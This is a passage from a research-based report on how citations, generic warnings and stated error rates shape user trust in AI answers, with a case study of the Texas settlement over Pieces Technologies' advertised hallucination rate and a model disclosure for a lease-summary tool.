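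Many AI tools put links beside their claims. A link lets users check an answer, but it may also reassure people who never open it.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations were irrelevant because they came from other people's questions.

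Trust averaged 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The estimated rise for random citations was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13. The researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a rise this small could easily be chance. Their analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

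Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. This count is generous because it includes anyone who held the mouse over a citation to see its web address. When participants checked a random citation, their trust in the answer averaged 7.6, about the same as for answers with no citation. Seeing the address seems to have removed any trust an irrelevant source had added, but participants did not trust the chatbot's later answers less.

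In the much larger experiment by Li and Aral, links raised trust by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. Replacing one valid link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree.

The 0.09-point rise in trust is tiny, but for one question the added trust was clearly misplaced. When the researchers asked Google about government policies to fight inflation, its AI listed higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Participants trusted this answer significantly more when they could see the links, although the article's title alone should have made them suspicious.

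Links can also help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with links, an explanation, both or neither. Links led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while explanations led them to accept more right and wrong answers alike.

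The two findings on links are compatible. The people who judged Google's answers only had to rate them, so they had little reason to open a link. Theta's users had to commit to their own answer, and a link could help them do that. The shop owner is more like Theta's users, since she has to decide whether to send her notice. But she may not feel the need to look anything up if the summary already seems clear.

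In an earlier part of the Theta research, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

### Contradictions that a filter might delete

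Participants accepted Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. In the sessions with ChatGPT, the chatbot also contradicted itself, for instance by saying that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but also that each had hosted twice. Participants who noticed such contradictions often asked further questions.

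A filter could remove this kind of warning by deleting one of two conflicting claims. Suppose the shop owner's tool also uses her landlord's letter, and its draft summary gives the notice period as sixty days in one sentence and six months in another. A filter that compares the draft only with the lease would delete the correct figure, six months, and keep sixty days. She would then not see the contradiction that might have sent her back to the documents. Kim and colleagues did not test filtered explanations, so this is a prediction from their result.

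### A notice about hallucinations

One group in the Google experiment read a notice that resembled a vendor's advertisement. Li and Aral adapted it from Google's own description of its AI search. According to the notice, the tool supported its answers with "high-quality web results", which allowed it to "significantly mitigate some of the known limitations", including hallucination. The notice also listed drawbacks, such as bias and the risk of misinterpreting sources.

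On average, the notice changed neither people's trust in the answers nor their willingness to share them with a friend. But it raised both among people who had never used generative AI. It also made people without a college degree significantly more willing to share the answers, though the evidence that it raised their trust was weaker.

These group results need to be replicated, because only about 125 people who had never used generative AI saw the notice, and the researchers compared so many groups that some differences would appear by chance. The pattern is plausible, though, because people who have never used a tool have little besides its description to judge it by. Similarly, in the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy rate mattered less once people had seen how well the model did. Far more people have used AI now than in 2024, so the group that such a notice can influence has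 probably shrunk.

The average result doesn't show that a "hallucination-filtered" badge would be harmless. The notice listed drawbacks as well as benefits, and a two-word badge has no room for drawbacks. The answers in this group also had no links, so the experiment measured whether a claim about hallucinations raises trust but could not measure whether it leads people to check fewer sources.

Participants had little distrust of AI for the notice to reduce. Another group saw the same answers presented as ordinary search results and were told that AI had not written them. Their trust was only 0.04 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant under a stricter test (p = 0.27). Their willingness to share the answers was 0.14 points higher, and this difference remained significant under the stricter test.

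Showing users a number had a stronger effect than showing them the notice. Another group saw a line stating what percentage of users had found AI-generated information on the topic helpful. The researchers made up the percentages, drawing them at random from a high range (65% to 95%) or a low one (5% to 35%). Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages, a difference more than twice the effect of adding links. This suggests that people may respond more to a figure such as "over 75%" than to a general description of safeguards, although the study used invented user ratings rather than error rates.

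### How often people check

Whether a filter lets more errors through depends on how much people checked answers before it was added. These experiments provide some direct measurements of that checking, which surveys do not.

| Experiment | What counted as a check | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Holding the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
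| Kim and colleagues, medical questions | Opening a link in the answer | 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group |
| Do and Geyer, original text | Opening the Wikipedia link | 58% of biographies |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, no colours | Asking a useful follow-up question after a one-query comparison | 2 of 19 people |

The difference in rates is partly due to the tasks. Participants in the citation experiment had no stake in the answers, while the biography readers had to judge a statement and had a single link, which the researchers had told them to treat as accurate.

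If these rates are typical, a filter that removes 60% of errors would let fewer errors through than before, even if all these users stopped checking. This assumes that they use the tool as they did before and that the remaining errors are no harder to spot. A filter that removes 30% would be riskier for people who check as often as the biography readers did. The experiments did not sample the professionals who check nearly everything and have the most to lose.

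People also overstate how much they check. In the medical experiment, participants reported using their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, about twice the share for which they opened a link. Part of the gap may come from different ideas of what reading a source means. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to give the same answer as the AI. The 67% of chatbot users who told Pyae that they double-check information may likewise include many who only glance at a source.

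Seeing an AI answer affected how much independent research people did far more than the wording around the answer did. People without AI reported basing their answers on their own internet searches for 93% of the medical questions, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. With hedges, the figure was 23% or 27%, differences from 19% that could be due to chance. People without AI had little choice but to search, so the comparison exaggerates how far AI answers replaced checking.

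## How a guarantee should be disclosed

The most common disclosure on AI products is a one-line warning that the system can make mistakes. Vendors can easily add it to any product because it gives no details, but it is less clear that it helps people catch errors.

### General warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, written to fit two diagnoses equally well, and chose a diagnosis for each. They then read an argument for the other diagnosis, presented as ChatGPT's, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

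The trial's margin of error is wide enough that the notice could have cut switching to roughly 8% or raised it to roughly 32%, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect. The cases also had no clearly right answer, so a student who switched was not necessarily over-relying.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), had a better result. In it, 419 Americans saw 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained small inventions and six contained large ones. About half the participants saw a warning with each answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised the share of small inventions that people recognised as inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and the share of large ones from 48% to 57%. It did not change how they rated the correct answers.

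The students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.15 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully), half the average in earlier studies of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues think the students' trust was already so low that the notice could hardly reduce it. The Americans were much less suspicious to begin with, and they missed three quarters of the small inventions.

The tasks differed too. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate each answer's accuracy, which gave them an immediate use for the warning. The students had already committed to a diagnosis. No study has varied both starting trust and task, so it isn't clear which matters more. The shop owner, though, is trying to end her lease, and nobody will ask her to rate the summary's accuracy. Even in the American experiment, the warning did not stop people from liking false answers or choosing to share them.

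In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a reminder to verify AI advice and adapt it to the problem. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law-school entrance test and make two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, with a small bonus for correct answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the reminder at the end of the advice.

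On the logic questions, the reminder raised the share of bad advice that people resisted from 44% to 56%. People also followed good advice slightly more often (71% versus 66%), though that difference could be due to chance. On the jar task, the reminder did not make people significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Participants had nothing to check the advice against, so the experiment measured whether a reminder makes people reconsider, but not whether it leads them to check a source.

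A warning might even reassure some readers. One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. The study had only 52 participants and found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared. Its measure of influence is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one.

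Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues researchers have tried. They think telling users where a system tends to fail is more promising.

### Naming the weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the main test of this idea in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each of their 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. One group worked alone, and a second had help from a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two weak categories, such as woodpeckers of two similar species. A third group had the same help, plus a note beside each weak item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

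On the reviews and the birds, but not the satellite images, people with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone. They did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without notes in any of the three jobs. The notes significantly improved accuracy over the AI alone in only one of the six weak categories, the woodpeckers. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the results when they describe the study as showing better error verification and appropriate reliance in all three jobs. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

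The hotel reviews show how hard it is to act on a stated rate. A review is either genuine or fake, so where the AI was right 20% of the time, people could have been right 80% of the time by reversing its answer, but the notes made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The woodpecker note worked better, perhaps because people could look at the bird again and see the difference. A note about notice periods would similarly help the shop owner more if it linked to the clause.

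Cabrera and colleagues also report that the notes made people rely more on the AI for items without a note. This would be another form of the implied truth effect, but the difference from the group that saw no notes was not significant. Trust ratings did not change.

Another approach is to teach people an AI's weak spots before they start using it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, using rules that software had derived from an AI's past errors. The lessons improved people's accuracy on an image task but not on exam questions they answered with help from GPT-3.5.

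Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, since a person may know that the AI will fail without being able to answer the question themselves. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting its failures, and the average gain was large. But the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and there was no control group that went without the lesson.

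The lesson also made people's predictions worse in four subjects. On moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied descriptions that did not fit the questions. So a vendor needs to name weak topics in terms that users can recognise, such as "clauses on notice periods" rather than "complex conditional provisions".

Many errors will still fall outside a list of weak topics. Stringham and colleagues looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time, using a set of school mathematics problems that covered 49 skills. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. As models improve, their errors may become more scattered, and a user who checks only the listed topics would then miss most errors.

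More detail doesn't always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often, while another fine-grained display discouraged them from checking outside sources.

### Stating a rate

A user who knows which topics a tool handles badly still needs to know how often it gets them wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that 85% accuracy on a standard test means anything to an everyday user, and they call for simple summaries of expected performance. The best evidence on how to write such a summary comes from medicine and weather forecasting, not from AI.

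Counts are easier to use than percentages when a reader has to combine several figures. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The doctors got 10% of the problems right when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as counts of patients. Readers face the same kind of problem with a filter's removal rate, which they have to combine with the starting error rate to work out how many errors remain. A disclosure can give them the result in counts: "Of 1,000 statements, 100 were wrong. The filter removed 75 of those, and 25 remain."

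The format matters less for a single rate. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) found in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* that people understood simple percentages slightly better than counts. A vendor that has already calculated the residual error rate could therefore write either "2%" or "2 in 100".

The disclosure should use the same denominator throughout. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997), people judged a disease that killed 1,286 people in 10,000 to be riskier than one that killed 24.14 in 100. A vendor that mixed denominators could unintentionally make one topic look worse than another.

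Readers may also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked people in five cities what such a forecast meant. The correct answer is that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose it, and many people in the European cities thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A filter's "90%" is at least as ambiguous, since it could refer to answers, claims or the errors removed. Few users would guess that a conformal guarantee is an average over answers to all kinds of questions.

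Confidence levels are probably even harder to understand. *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals* (Hoekstra et al., 2014) gave 120 researchers six false statements about what a 95% confidence interval means, and on average they accepted more than three as true. If trained researchers make these mistakes, most customers will not understand "at most 5% of claims are false, with 90% confidence". The confidence level belongs in a technical note for buyers who can use it.

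No study seems to have asked users of AI filters what they think any of these figures mean. A vendor could easily test this by showing customers the proposed wording and asking how many of the next 100 statements they expect to be wrong.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

The Texas attorney general has already challenged one vendor over its advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. The software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate. Its marketing said it kept errors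 down with "highly tuned adversarial AI" and "board-certified clinician oversight", as quoted in Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements*.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time so it could produce the summaries. The two sides filed an agreement in court in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024), and Paxton announced it on 18 September.

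Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its stated rate was accurate. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. The company said the agreement did not mention safety and dealt only with how Pieces reported hallucinations on a severity scale it had spent years developing. It added that the industry had no common scale. Pieces paid no penalty, and no court ruled on whether the advertised rate was correct.

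The company accepted several duties for five years, though the state can end them earlier. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), whenever the company advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must clearly disclose the metric's "meaning or definition" and the "method, procedure, or any other process" used to calculate it. It must not mislead customers about accuracy or testing, and it must give them documents describing the type of data and models behind the product, its intended purpose, its known limitations and the misuses that make errors more likely.

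These duties address gaps in the advertised rate. A reader could not tell from "1 per 100,000" alone whether the unit was a summary or a single claim. Across 5.4 million summaries, the rate allows up to 54 severe errors if the unit was a summary, and up to 1,080 if it was a claim and each summary contained 20. The rate also leaves out every error the company did not class as severe.

A rate this low is hard to demonstrate. By the usual statistical rule, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 cases and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 per 100,000. At five minutes per case, clinicians would need 25,000 hours to do this. The company may have had another basis for its figure, and a duty to disclose its method would let hospitals judge whether the figure is sound.

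WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* explains that the agreement lets Pieces instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support its advertising. This option is a weakness because an auditor could confirm a rate without customers learning what it measures, and the history of bond ratings suggests that auditors may be more generous to companies that pay them. Requiring both the audit and the definition would be better.

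### Duties elsewhere

The Texas agreement binds one company, but the FTC can act against deceptive advertising across the United States, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In September 2024, it began Operation AI Comply, a campaign against exaggerated claims about AI. Blanchard and colleagues report that one target, DoNotPay, paid $193,000 after marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

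A later case involves a product more like a hallucination filter. According to the FTC's *FTC Order Requires Workado to Back Up Artificial Intelligence Detection Claims* (2025), Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent tests found it was 53% accurate on general text. The company had trained the model to classify only academic writing. A hallucination filter that a vendor tested on simple leases and sold for all leases could mislead customers in the same way.

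According to the FTC's guidance *.com Disclosures* (2013), a disclosure may qualify a claim but cannot make up for a false one, so a company whose small print contradicts its advertisement has to change the advertisement. Under this rule, a vendor could use a note to explain the scope of "hallucination-free linked citations", but not to take back a promise of hallucination-free answers.

Companies can also be responsible for what their AI tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

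The European Union goes further for some systems. Article 15 of its AI Act requires companies to declare the accuracy of high-risk AI systems, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

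The European duty would probably not help the shop owner, because a tool that summarises leases for tenants is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even for a high-risk system, the instructions go to the organisation that uses it, such as an employer, and may not reach the people who read its output. The Act also lets the company choose the metric, within limits that technical standards may set, so a company could declare an accuracy figure that barely reflects the errors its users care about.

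### Rewriting "90% hallucination-free"

Suppose the vendor of the lease tool advertises its summaries as "90% hallucination-free". In its test, the tool summarised 500 leases, and each summary had ten statements left after filtering. The vendor means that 450 of the 500 summaries had no unsupported statements. The table shows what the vendor could publish instead, using invented figures, and how much evidence there is that each part would help users.

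| Part | What the vendor would publish | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter checks | Whether each statement in the summary agrees with the lease. It does not look for clauses the summary leaves out. | Untested for filters |
| Against what | The lease you uploaded. It does not check later letters, other agreements or the law. | Untested for filters |
| Unit and residual error rate | 100 of the 5,000 statements that passed (2 in 100) had no support in the lease. They were spread over 50 of the 500 summaries. | Tests in medicine support clear counts; untested for filters |
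| Weakest topics | Notice periods and break clauses: 30 of 500 statements (6 in 100). All other topics: 70 of 4,500 (1.6 in 100). | Tested on other AI tasks, with mixed results |
| What the filter removed | 250 of 350 unsupported statements, and 350 of 5,250 supported ones. | Untested |
| Test data and date | 500 English commercial leases, none with later amendments. Two solicitors compared every statement with the lease in October 2026. We will retest when we change the model. | Untested |
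| What you must still check | Open the linked clause before you act on a date, a sum of money or a notice period. Look for later letters that change the lease. | General reminders have mixed results; links helped people reject wrong answers in one experiment |

Separate error rates for each topic can change what a user does. The user from the earlier example, who needs one minute per check and loses 50 minutes to each error, should check whenever more than 2% of statements are wrong. The overall rate is exactly 2%, so she has no reason to prefer checking or not checking. From the breakdown, she can see that she should check statements about notice periods and break clauses and skip the rest.

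Checking all 5,000 statements in the test would take her 5,000 minutes and save 5,000, so she would gain nothing. Checking only the 500 on the weak topics would take 500 minutes and save 1,500. This assumes that she acts on every statement and that her checks catch every error.

The shop owner doesn't need the breakdown to decide whether to check the notice period. A mistake there would cost her so much that she should check at any error rate above about 1 in 800, and the rates for even the better topics are far higher. She does need to notice that the filter compared the summary only with the lease. That might remind her of the letter she signed two years ago, which none of the error rates in the table take into account.

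Nobody would put the whole table beside a summary. The vendor could publish it on a linked page and show a shorter version next to any statement about notice:

> This statement was checked only against your lease, not later letters. About 6 in 100 statements like this are wrong. Open clause 14 before you give notice.

The short version follows three principles that Cabrera and colleagues drew from earlier research. A note should give users something they can act on, be simple, and cover only common or serious failures. Their experiment tested notes that followed these principles, but did not compare them with notes that did not. The exact wording here is untested.

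### Will users read it?

Many users won't act on a disclosure. Many refrigerator buyers responded to neither of the labels they saw, and people in one chatbot experiment rarely checked citations. Repetition will make this worse, since people stop noticing a message they see every day. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their reminder might lose its effect over time, and suggest showing such messages only when error rates are particularly high.

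This is a good argument against relying on a long document, but a weaker one against publishing it. A hospital or law firm choosing a tool has more reason to study the figures than someone reading one summary. Researchers and competitors can test the figures, and a regulator can compare them with the advertising. Requiring Massachusetts water utilities to send reports to their customers reduced violations. A vendor that had to publish its error rate for break clauses would also have a reason to lower it.

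A compulsory format would also protect candid vendors. If one vendor publishes "6 in 100" for its weakest topic and a rival advertises only "90% hallucination-free", some customers will choose the rival even if its filter is worse. This prediction is based on research on other markets, because no study has compared sales of AI tools with and without full disclosure.

### Could candour put people off?

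An honest error rate might also lead people to reject good answers. The experiments on warnings give only limited support to this worry. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated true answers as highly with a warning as without one, and the reminder on the logic questions did not reduce people's use of good advice.

The results of the jar task were less reassuring. Bo and colleagues counted participants as relying on the advice if their answers moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the reminder raised resistance to bad advice by 8 points but lowered the use of good advice by 6. Both changes could be due to chance. If they were real, the reminder would help only when more than about 43% of the advice that people disagreed with was bad. That was plausible in an experiment where half the advice was bad, but not in a tool with a 2% error rate. Another group, which saw doubtful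 words highlighted in the advice, became significantly less likely to adopt good advice in full.

But those participants could only accept or reject the advice, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. A disclosure that sends users to a source also lets them check the answer. If the notice period in the summary is right, the shop owner who opens her lease loses fifteen minutes and can still use the answer. Under-reliance would be more harmful for someone who can't check and has no better source, such as a tenant who has lost her copy of the lease. A vendor should therefore tell users how to check, not just to be careful.
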